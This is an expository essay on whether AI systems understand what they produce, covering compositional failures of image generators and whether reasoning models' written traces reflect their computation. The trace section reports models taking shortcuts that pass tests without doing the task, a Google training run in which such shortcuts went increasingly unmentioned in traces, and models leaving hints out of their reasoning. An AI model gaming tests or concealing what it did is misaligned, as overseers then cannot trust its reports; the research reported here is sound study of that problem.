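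Two years later, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024), in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, tested DALL-E 3 on 35 similar prompts for physical relations. A language model, GPT-4, normally adds detail to a prompt before DALL-E 3 draws it, so they told GPT-4 to leave the prompts unchanged. People accepted the pictures 45% of the time, up from 16.9% for physical relations with DALL-E 2. DALL-E 3 often drew the wrong number of objects when a prompt asked for more than three. When prompts asked for "something that is not" a snail, a potato or some other thing, people accepted only 12.3% of the pictures, because DALL-E 3 usually drew the thing it was supposed to leave out. That rose to 40.7% when GPT-4 could rewrite the prompt. Conwell and colleagues compare this to how people think of a white bear when told not to. The comparison is limited, because a person who can't help thinking of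 something can still draw something else.

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, also tested DALL-E 3 on the 75 prompts from 2022, with some rewording, and found a large improvement. For "on", "near" and "in", people accepted over 80% of the pictures, compared with under 40% for DALL-E 2. The researchers then swapped the roles in 30 of the prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger".

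Swapping the roles in a prompt helps show whether a model follows the stated relation or ignores word order and draws the more familiar scene. A model that follows the relation should do about equally well on both versions, while one that always draws the familiar scene will get the tiger chasing the rabbit right and the rabbit chasing the tiger wrong. DALL-E 3 did significantly worse on the swapped prompts, especially with "on", "in" and "chasing". The swap made little difference for "near" and "touching", as expected, because a cup near a spoon is also a spoon near a cup. Fu and colleagues also tried 60 prompts with three things and two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder, and the results were poor for most combinations.

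The evidence that familiarity explains these failures is suggestive but not strong. Conwell and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 did better on prompts whose phrases are more common in books (a correlation of 0.43), but they used only 35 prompts. Fu and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely each prompt was as a sentence, and the correlation with performance was just 0.09. That figure may be low partly because it was calculated from individual pictures, which vary a lot, rather than from the average for each prompt. DALL-E 3 seems to have relied on familiar combinations, but not always.

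### A three-year bet

While researchers were running these tests, the blogger Scott Alexander had money on the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* tells the story. In June 2022 he wrote that DALL-E 2's trouble with compositionality would probably go away with a few months of further research. Some readers answered that AI was only a "stochastic parrot". One of them, Vitor, thought that the failures came from the lack of "an actual internal world model" and that fixing them might be as hard as building a complete artificial intelligence. He and Alexander bet $100 on five prompts:

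- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw each prompt ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, one or more of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disputes. Some models of the time refused to draw people, so the pictures could show robots instead.

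In September 2022 Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had tried Google's Imagen with robots and thought it had passed on the cat, the llama and the basketball, if a robot in a small hat counted as a farmer. Readers protested, so Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labelling company called Surge, had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted only the cat, because the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet stayed open.

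| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 (Alexander had claimed 3) | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern |

The early mistakes were like those in the experiments. DALL-E 2 drew the astronaut, the fox and the lipstick, but put the lipstick on the astronaut, where it is more usual, rather than on the fox. By January 2024, DALL-E 3 drew attractive pictures, but the raven still had no key and the llama's bell was still not on its tail.

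The bet's rule was generous because it counted the best of ten pictures for each prompt. If each picture has a 10% chance of being right, a prompt has a 65% chance of at least one right picture in ten, and the model has about a 77% chance of passing on three or more of the five prompts, so it would probably have won the bet. GPT-4o did much better than the rule required. Alexander reports that it got all five pictures right on the first attempt, which a model that was right 10% of the time would do on average once in 100,000 tries.

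Alexander then gave GPT-4o a harder prompt, for a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet. The fox had to have a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. Alexander suggested that it was like a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove this and that the model had access to the prompt the whole time. He still concluded that real understanding is pattern matching with deeper patterns, and that people and models therefore differ in degree and not in kind.

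### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had "mastered" compositionality, as Alexander's opening sentence implied. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in training data, and developers can patch a known weakness without solving the general problem. Marcus then asked GPT-4o for five characters lined up on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor with a bicycle that has no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel.

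Marcus is right that five prompts can't show a general ability. His worry about training data is also reasonable, but it doesn't explain every success, because GPT-4o also succeeded on a prompt Marcus wrote himself, in which a scientist at a nightclub balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. That combination is new, though not very different from the farmer with the red basketball.

The stage test may show more about a model's trouble drawing abnormal bodies than about its grasp of relations. Four of the five characters have an abnormal number of arms, legs, heads or wheels. The errors Marcus lists in the first picture are all wrong numbers of parts, and he mentions no confusion about who was carrying what. The test also requires all five characters to be right at once. If GPT-4o got each character right 80% of the time, it would get all five right in only 33% of pictures, and it would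 fail four times in a row about one time in five. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions were so hard for language models for the same reason, because every move had to be right.

Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. As stated, the prediction would be hard to prove wrong, since anyone can keep adding characters to the scene until a model makes a mistake. A fairer test would fix the number of characters and the kinds of relation in advance, use new prompts written on the day of the test, and report what share of all the pictures were correct.

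Alexander's comparison with human memory has a similar weakness. It is meant to explain a failure as one of performance, not competence, but it could explain any failure on any long prompt. However, he also made a testable prediction, that models would cope once they could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and carry on.

### Longer prompts

Older tests with short prompts are no longer very informative about the best models. GenEval, a widely used set of 553 prompts for things like two objects or a colored object, has become too easy, and *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes a harder successor. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), which presents an openly available model, reports GenEval scores of 0.98 for drawing two objects, 0.84 for giving each object the right color and only 0.53 for counting. The problem that the hedgehog's clothes illustrated is mostly solved for short prompts, but models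 can still draw the wrong number of objects even when a prompt asks for no more than four.

*Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, introduces a much harder test with 1,080 prompts. A third of the prompts test composition, and each of these includes around 15 to 25 things, attributes, relations or pieces of text. The rest test what the paper calls reasoning, where the model has to infer something the prompt leaves out. For example, if the prompt describes a fist squeezing a ripe tomato, the picture should show juice bursting out. Another AI model looks at each picture and answers about a dozen yes-or-no questions written for that prompt.

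Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest of 38 models, with 89.7% for composition and 82.7% for reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-Image scored 79.8% and 69.0%, and its successor, GPT-Image-1.5, scored 85.5% and 74.6%. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an older open model, scored 40.4% and 34.5%.

These percentages measure how many checklist questions a model's pictures pass, not how many pictures are flawless. Nano Banana Pro got 83.4% on prompts with many relations. If a prompt has 15 relations and each has an independent 83.4% chance of being right, only about 7% of pictures will have all 15 right. Errors probably cluster in the hardest prompts, which would make the true figure higher. Even so, a model can score well on this test and still rarely get every detail of a picture right.

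Comparing scores from different papers is also risky. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports that a new way of feeding the prompt to Qwen-Image raised its score for many relations from 80.0% to 87.7%. But Li and colleagues had given the same model 65.6% on the same category with the same AI grader. Differences in how the test was run evidently affected the score more than the new method did.

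Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, compared four commercial systems on 48 detailed descriptions of real photographs. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, while the other two scored in the sixties. The top two lost points mainly for miscounted objects and malformed shapes. Because the prompts describe real photographs, few of the scenes are as strange as a rabbit chasing a tiger, and a model can often get them right by drawing what is usual. Abdoli and colleagues think image models have trouble counting because nothing in their design explicitly represents a requirement like "exactly four objects". That is plausible, but they didn't look inside the models to check.

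### Planning before drawing

In April 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, which has a "thinking mode" that "adds reasoning and tool use to the image generation process", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the system plans the composition and works out the spatial relations between things before drawing, and that it is OpenAI's first image model to build in the architecture of its o-series reasoning models. PetaPixel used the verb "think" in its headline, *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026). McDermott's warning about program loops called "UNDERSTAND" also applies here.

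Li and colleagues had OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, rewrite their prompts to spell out everything the prompts implied. This raised Qwen-Image's score on logic puzzles from 41.1% to 85.1% without any change to the image model. Qwen-Image could draw answers that it hadn't been able to work out. If a chatbot combines two such models, the reasoning a user admires in a picture may come from the language model.

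Rewriting the prompt didn't always work. One prompt implied that a car's wheels had become square, and the model still drew round wheels when the rewritten prompt asked for square ones outright. Li and colleagues attribute this to the strong association the model has learned between wheels and roundness, which would also explain Marcus's trouble with unusual bodies. Planning can also make some results worse. When BAGEL, an open model, reasoned in text before drawing, its score on reasoning rose from 34.1% to 41.9%, but its score on composition fell from 46.4% to 39.6%, apparently because its plans sometimes left out things the prompt had asked for.

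OpenAI has since released two more versions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) says the new model is better at "understanding complex visual instructions". Images 2.6, released in November, lets developers choose how much the model plans before it draws. OpenAI advises them that more planning can help with relationships between objects but can also introduce unwanted changes, as happened with BAGEL.

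This setting would allow a good test of what the planning does. Researchers could give the model ordinary and role-swapped prompts, with little planning and then with a lot. If planning works out who is doing what, it should help most with role-swapped prompts such as the rabbit chasing the tiger, where the usual roles are wrong. If it only adds detail, the pictures for both kinds of prompt should improve about equally, or not at all.

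### The pelican and the road sign

Willison often tests new models by asking for a pelican riding a bicycle. In April 2026, Willison (2026) shared a picture that someone else had made with Images 2.0 by combining several such tests. The prompt described a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The scene was supposed to look very chaotic, but with all of them just managing to balance.

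In the picture, a panicked-looking pelican pedals along a dirt track with the astronaut on its back and a wild-looking horse on top of the astronaut. A police car is chasing them, and a slice of pizza, a can and a cowboy hat are falling through the air. A road sign in the background reads "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". Willison checked the prompt and found that it hadn't mentioned a sign.

The best evidence in the picture is the order of the riders. Photographs of astronauts on horses are rare, and photographs of horses on astronauts are rarer still. Marcus used a horse riding an astronaut as a test in 2022 because a model that follows common patterns will put the astronaut on top. Images 2.0 got that relation and two others right in the same stack. This is one picture that someone chose to share, so it doesn't show how reliable the model is, but DALL-E 3 had trouble with just two relations at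 a time.

The pelican's panic is weaker evidence, because the prompt asked for chaos and a frightened face is an ordinary way to draw it. The panic also belongs to a character in the picture. People don't assume that a cartoonist who draws a frightened bird is frightened, and they have no more reason to assume it of an image model.

The sign is more interesting because it suits the scene well and wasn't in the prompt. Perhaps the system represented the scene as absurd and chose words to comment on it, a modest version of what a person does when making a joke. Or perhaps its training data contained many chaotic cartoons with signs expressing exasperation, and "why are you like this" is a stock phrase that suits nearly all of them. A language model may also have written the words while planning the picture. One picture isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but someone could run the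 prompt many times and vary the scene. If a wedding with a missing groom produced a sign about the groom, and a calm scene produced no sign, the joke would be harder to explain as a stock phrase.

Chance matters more for jokes than for experiments, because people share the funny pictures and delete the rest. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one in a million contained an apt joke by accident, that would produce 4,000 such images a week.

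### Inside an image model

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity to find out what it represents. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) did this with an early version of Stable Diffusion to find out whether it kept track of depth or only imitated the surface look of photographs. The model had trained on flat pictures with no information about distance, but its pictures usually looked like consistent three-dimensional scenes.

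Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures with an image model, using 15 noise-removing steps for each, and kept the 617 that were suitable. Other programs estimated how far away each part of a finished picture was and which part was the main object. The researchers then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to read the same information from the model's internal activity. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), the probe's outline of the main object scored 0.85 against the other program's outline. A probe on an untrained copy of the network scored at most 0.30, so the information came from training and not just from the size of the network.

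The probe could outline the main object at the second of the 15 steps, when a person would have seen almost nothing but noise. It could detect the layout of a hotel room by the fifth step, while the program that estimated depth from the picture itself couldn't until the eleventh. The model seems to determine roughly where things will be before it fills in how they look.

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, which was the difficulty with the true and false statements in Llama. To test for this, Chen and colleagues changed the model's internal activity while it was drawing. They shifted the internal outline of the main object sideways and up or down, keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same, and the object in the finished picture tended to move with it. The object's outline in the new picture matched the shifted one with a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.46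 when they made no change. Changing the internal depth information changed the picture's apparent depth in the same way. The model was therefore using this information to draw. They also mention that Kim and colleagues independently found a more complicated representation of depth in another diffusion model.

This counts against the idea that image models only stitch together surface patterns. It also complicates Vitor's diagnosis. Stable Diffusion scored 0 out of 5 when Alexander tried his prompts on it in 2022, and Vitor blamed such failures on the lack of an internal world model. But an early version of the model did have a simple internal model of the scene, in the sense that it represented where things were and drew accordingly. That spatial information was evidently not enough to get the key into the raven's mouth, and the position of a fox in front of an astronaut doesn't determine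 which of them should wear the lipstick.

The trouble may have come partly from how these models processed the prompt. DALL-E 2 and early versions of Stable Diffusion relied on CLIP to turn the prompt into numbers. Conwell and Ullman suspected that CLIP captured word order only weakly, so that "a spoon in a cup" and "a cup in a spoon" would produce similar numbers. Marcus and colleagues cite a test of word order in which CLIP and similar models did hardly better than guessing. An image model that receives nearly the same numbers for both prompts can't reliably draw the right picture, however well it represents space. Li and colleagues observe that recent models have benefited from using stronger language models to process the prompt, which fits this explanation.

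### Faces and hands

Willison also noticed that the astronaut in the pelican picture had "prehensile toes", apparently for gripping the bird. Viewers are likely to misjudge a detail like this in the opposite direction from how they misjudge the pelican's face.

People readily read feelings into what they see. Most viewers thought Heider and Simmel's triangle was a bully, even though it had no face. A model trained on a great many drawings of faces will draw a good one whether or not it keeps track of who is riding whom, so an expressive face should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether it does. The face is evidence that the model can draw faces, but viewers tend to give it much more credit than that. When a face is as expressive as the pelican's, they may think that whatever drew it must know what panic is like, or at least have grasped the joke.

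People make the reverse mistake with a deformed hand when they count six fingers and decide that the model has no idea what it is drawing. Many people who understand hands can't draw them, though most would notice a sixth finger. Extra fingers are evidence that a model doesn't keep an exact count of parts, and the low scores for counting support this. They are much weaker evidence about how it handles relations. Abdoli and colleagues grade an extra limb and a wrong spatial relation as separate errors, and a picture can contain either without the other. The astronaut's toes were wrong, but he was in the right place, under the horse and on top of the pelican.

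A test of whether an image model follows the relations described in a prompt should include both "a spoon in a cup" and "a cup on a spoon". It should count all the pictures, including those with badly drawn hands.

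## Is a model's written reasoning a record of its thinking?

Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model may write several pages in which it tries an approach, writes "wait", corrects a mistake and starts again. Chatbots often display this text, or a summary of it, under a label such as "thinking". It may be the most human-looking text that language models produce, and readers could easily believe they are watching the model think. Researchers have tested that belief by comparing the written reasoning with the answers that follow it and with the model's internal activity.

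### How models learn to write traces

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) use R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to explain the training. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check. It makes several attempts, each with a trace and an answer, and the program marks the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to write text like the attempts with correct answers and less likely to write text like the others.

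This procedure doesn't check the trace. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and three end in the right answer. If one of those three contains two mistakes that cancel out, the training reinforces the mistakes as well.

Words like "wait" and "aha" were already in the human writing used in pretraining. If attempts that contain "wait" end correctly more often, training that rewards correct answers makes the word more common. The word may help because people who write "wait" usually go on to correct something, so a model that continues the text plausibly will tend to do the same. Or it may help for a reason unrelated to its meaning.

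DeepSeek's researchers were especially impressed by an "aha moment", in which R1 seemed to have a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person says "aha" when something has changed in their mind, but a model has no such internal state, and each step differs from the last only in having one more token of input. This argument is hasty, because something in the model's internal activity made "aha" a likely next word, and a reader of the trace can't tell whether the new idea was already present in that activity.

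Developers also deliberately make traces more readable. An earlier version of the model, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. DeepSeek retrained it on carefully chosen English traces, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues, its answers got slightly worse. The researchers add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the actual traces of their main models, so someone who reads ChatGPT's "thinking" is usually reading a summary.

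### Mazes and borrowed traces

Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether a trace leads to the answer in a way that a reader could follow and check. They set aside whether traces resemble human reasoning, which they consider hard to determine. R1's traces are almost impossible to check this way, because they ramble for pages in ordinary language. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models from scratch on a task where a program can check every step.

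The task was to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. A standard algorithm called A* solves such mazes by keeping a list of squares to explore and always choosing the one with the lowest score:

score = steps taken so far + estimated steps to the goal

The estimate ignores walls. If a square is 12 steps from the start, and the goal is five columns and three rows away, the score is 12 + 8 = 20. Each time A* adds a square to its list or finishes with one, it prints a line with the square's position and the two numbers that make up its score. A program can replay these lines, which form the trace, and reject the trace if any step breaks the rules, for example by entering a wall.

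Valmeekam and colleagues trained three models on 500,000 mazes with their correct paths. The first model's training data had only the mazes and paths. The second's also included the A* trace for each maze, and the third's paired each maze with a trace from a different maze. The researchers tested all three on 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, which had no loops, and on 1,000 cave-like mazes with open chambers.

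| Training data | New mazes solved | Cave-like mazes solved | Valid traces among correct answers to new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% | no traces |
| Paths and correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Paths and shuffled traces | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |

The third model wrote out a search unrelated to the maze it was given, then usually gave the right path for that maze. Further training that rewarded only correct answers, much like R1's, raised its score to 99.5%, but none of its traces were valid. The traces therefore did not show how the model solved the maze.

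Accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces, and recovered when they shuffled nearly all of them. They conclude that traces help by being consistent, whether or not they are correct. They also report broadly similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text.

The experiment shows that a trace can help without its meaning playing any part, but not that models never use a trace's meaning. When the model trained on correct traces answered correctly, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues treat this as evidence against a close link between trace and answer, because a perfect link would give 100%. But their standard is very strict, because one bad step makes a whole trace invalid, just as one bad move ruined a Tower of Hanoi solution. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, only 67% of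 its 400-step traces will be valid, even if it relies on every trace for its answer.

Stronger evidence comes from a second group of models, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls. Rewarding correct answers raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, while its share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Small slips don't explain why the answers improved as the traces got worse, though they could explain why many traces were invalid.

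The length of a trace can also mislead readers who take it as a sign of effort. For familiar kinds of maze, the models wrote more when A* needed more steps. But when the researchers gave a model an empty grid, where the path is obvious, it often kept writing until it ran out of space.

### How a trace can help

However, the model trained with the shuffled traces solved eight times as many mazes as the one trained on paths alone. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces improve answers. They object only to reading a trace to learn how the model reached its answer.

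One possible explanation is that writing gives a model more computation. The network runs again for every token, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens before it answers has run 1,000 more times than one that answers immediately, and later runs can draw on earlier ones. The model could use those runs for a calculation that the words don't mention. Valmeekam and colleagues didn't look inside their models for such a calculation. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that a trace works like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it.

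A model can also use its trace as it appears to, like notes on scratch paper. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408. To test whether it uses these numbers, a researcher could change the 68 to 78 and let the model continue from there. If it answers 418, it relied on the written numbers. If it still answers 408, it either noticed the mistake or had worked out the answer some other way.

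Models probably rely more on their traces when a task is too hard to do without them. Written intermediate steps are most informative in these cases, because the model had nowhere else to keep them. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, describes Google DeepMind research that found traces are more faithful on such tasks. This fits DeepSeek-V3.2's trouble with chains of equivalences when it wrote no trace.

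### What traces leave out

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models mention information that changes their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the options. When the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Kambhampati and colleagues say that such findings surprised people, and they see the surprise as a symptom of how strongly people assume that answers come from traces.

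A trace that omits a hint is incomplete, but the rest of it could still be accurate. The model might have worked through the question as it described and used the hint to choose between closely matched answers. The lack of a mention is also only weak evidence that the model didn't use the hint. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model used a hint, and that models mention the hints they use a quarter of the time and never mention the ones they don't use. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, the reader should lower the estimate only to 43%.

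Training can make traces less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's trace. A shortcut means getting credit without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

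Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's safety documentation. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the trace, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

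The penalty made certain words less likely to appear in the trace. That could happen without any intention to deceive, so these percentages don't establish that the model learned to lie. Determining whether the model represented the shortcut as something to hide would require examining its internal activity.

Before the penalty had any effect, the model failed to mention only 11.2% of its shortcuts, so it mentioned them far more often than Claude mentioned hints. One reason may be that working out how to cheat a test takes several steps, while following a hint takes none. Deflationists therefore can't conclude from the mazes that traces are always empty.

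The practical danger for most readers is that a fluent reasoning trace is persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which seeing the trace, or a summary of it, made people who could not check a model's answers more willing to accept them, right or wrong.

### Adding 36 and 59

The Anthropic study that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's steps from Dallas to Austin also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. Claude used two paths at the same time. Children instead learn to add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the one, and then add 3, 5 and 1.

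One path estimated the sum's approximate size. The other worked out only its last digit, which is always 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Neither path is enough by itself, but any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to the range from 88 to 97, the last digit makes it 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method, including carrying the one, but it had calculated the answer a different way. It had learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it. That text doesn't contain a method for adding numbers in a single pass through a neural network's layers, so Claude developed one separately during training.

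Claude adds along two paths, each of which supplies part of the answer, and combines the results. This is a small piece of real calculation, and rejecting it because no child adds that way would be the mechanistic chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf warn about. Claude's own explanation of how it adds is false, so an inflationist can't use it as proof that Claude adds like a person. A deflationist would also be wrong to conclude from the false explanation that Claude was only guessing. How much to call "reasoning" is partly a matter of definition, but it doesn't depend on whether Claude describes the process accurately.

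People also give false accounts of how they reached a decision. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who study consciousness, compare Claude's addition to this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They write that human introspection works mostly for slow, step-by-step calculations. In experiments on "choice blindness", for example, people explain why they made a choice that they didn't make. Like other comparisons with human errors, this one shows only that a false explanation is compatible with thinking. The evidence that Claude calculates comes from tracing the two paths.

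Claude gave this explanation after it had answered, and Kambhampati and colleagues rightly distinguish such explanations from traces. If Claude had written out the school method before answering, it might have used the carried 1 it had written down.

The same study found that Claude plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model had "rabbit" active internally before it began the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Claude never described this planning, so its written account can leave out part of its processing as well as describe a process that didn't happen, as in the addition example.

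### Unspoken words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a larger study of what models compute without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and introduced a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

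The researchers measured how small changes to the numbers that represent a token at each layer affected the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, they could then calculate

word scores = U × J × h

where h is the list of numbers at one layer, J is the table of average effects on the last layer, and U is the model's own table for turning the last layer into a score for each possible token. The words with the highest scores are those that the internal activity tends to make the model write at some point. Because J is an average over many texts, the lens can pick out words that the model is ready to use but doesn't use in the text at hand.

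With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and changed nothing else, the model's answer went from 8 to 6. In 50 similar prompts with a randomly chosen replacement, Sonnet 4.5's answer changed to match the replacement 70% of the time.

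Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the swap had changed the answer directly, which could happen if the "spider" pattern contained some of the pattern for "8". They swapped patterns for the intermediate step and for the answer at different depths in the network. Swapping the intermediate step worked best at a point about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computes "spider" first and then the number of legs.

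They also confirmed that models plan rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" made the line end in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the planned ending had influenced the words leading up to it. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

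One experiment may help to explain the mazes. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, a few layers later, "seven". A maze model could similarly write out a search of one maze while solving another, though nobody has shown that this happened.

The lens also encourages anthropomorphism, because it translates all internal activity into words that people use. When a model failed to suppress a thought that the researchers had told it to avoid, the lens showed "damn". This is weak evidence that the model was annoyed, because a list of human words will resemble human thoughts whatever produced it, just as a trace does. The swaps are much better evidence, since they test whether the activity behind a word has the effects the word suggests. Researchers could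 use them to investigate R1's "aha" by checking whether the new idea was active before the word appeared and whether removing that idea would change what came next.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is imperfect. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Swaps of number words also often failed, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other way. Anthropic was also studying its own models, but Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team studying the internals of language models, independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

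Future models may do more of their work without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposts a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model reason outside the usual sequence of written steps. The more a model does this, the less anyone can learn from its written reasoning about how it reached an answer.

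### Do terms from neuroscience add anything?

The "global workspace" in the study's title comes from a theory of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialized processes that work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the patterns their lens picks out, which they call the "J-space", play a similar role in a language model.

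They take no position on whether this involves any experience. But Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, opens by comparing the model's activity with what is "consciously accessible" in the reader's brain. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, noted wryly that Anthropic had reported reading Claude's thoughts before, and that this time the headlines said the company had found consciousness.

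If Gurnee and colleagues had followed McDermott's advice and called the J-space "G0034", replacing "spider" with "ant" would still have changed the answer from 8 to 6. The name "J-space" is justified only if it leads to predictions that could have been wrong.

Experiments supported some of the theory's predictions. If the J-space is separate from automatic processing, changing it should affect deliberate tasks but not routine ones. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

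Another part of the theory is that any process can use what is in the workspace. If so, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all at once, and it did. But across a wider range of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

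Dehaene and Naccache suggested further tests. In people, they say, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and an early draft of the study hadn't shown this for Claude. Later analyses found that when the evidence was ambiguous, the early layers represented the ambiguity and the J-space then settled on one possibility. In the theory, the workspace also has limited capacity, and Claude did somewhat worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind. The neuroscience vocabulary was useful here because it helped the researchers decide what to look for next.

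The comparison is loose in other respects. The J-space can hold about 25 words, which seem to amount to around six ideas, while most estimates for human working memory are three or four items. The brain keeps information in its workspace by sending signals in loops, but in these models the signals for each token pass through the layers in one direction. Dehaene and Naccache also point out that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its experiences. They call the finding a landmark but urge caution about comparing the model with a human mind.

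Not every match between the theory and the model counts as evidence either. People can report what is in their workspace, and Claude can report what is in its J-space. But as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, the lens was bound to find reportable patterns, because it selects patterns by their effect on the words a model writes. It does not select for the other properties, so finding them is stronger evidence.

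The word "conscious" adds much less. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it in the workspace, so for them a machine with a full workspace that also monitored itself would be conscious. A reader who thinks consciousness involves more than that has no reason to change their mind, because they disagree about the theory rather than about Claude. Readers can accept that the model worked out "spider" on the way to "8" without settling that disagreement, and the evidence for this intermediate step would be equally good if the study had never mentioned the brain.

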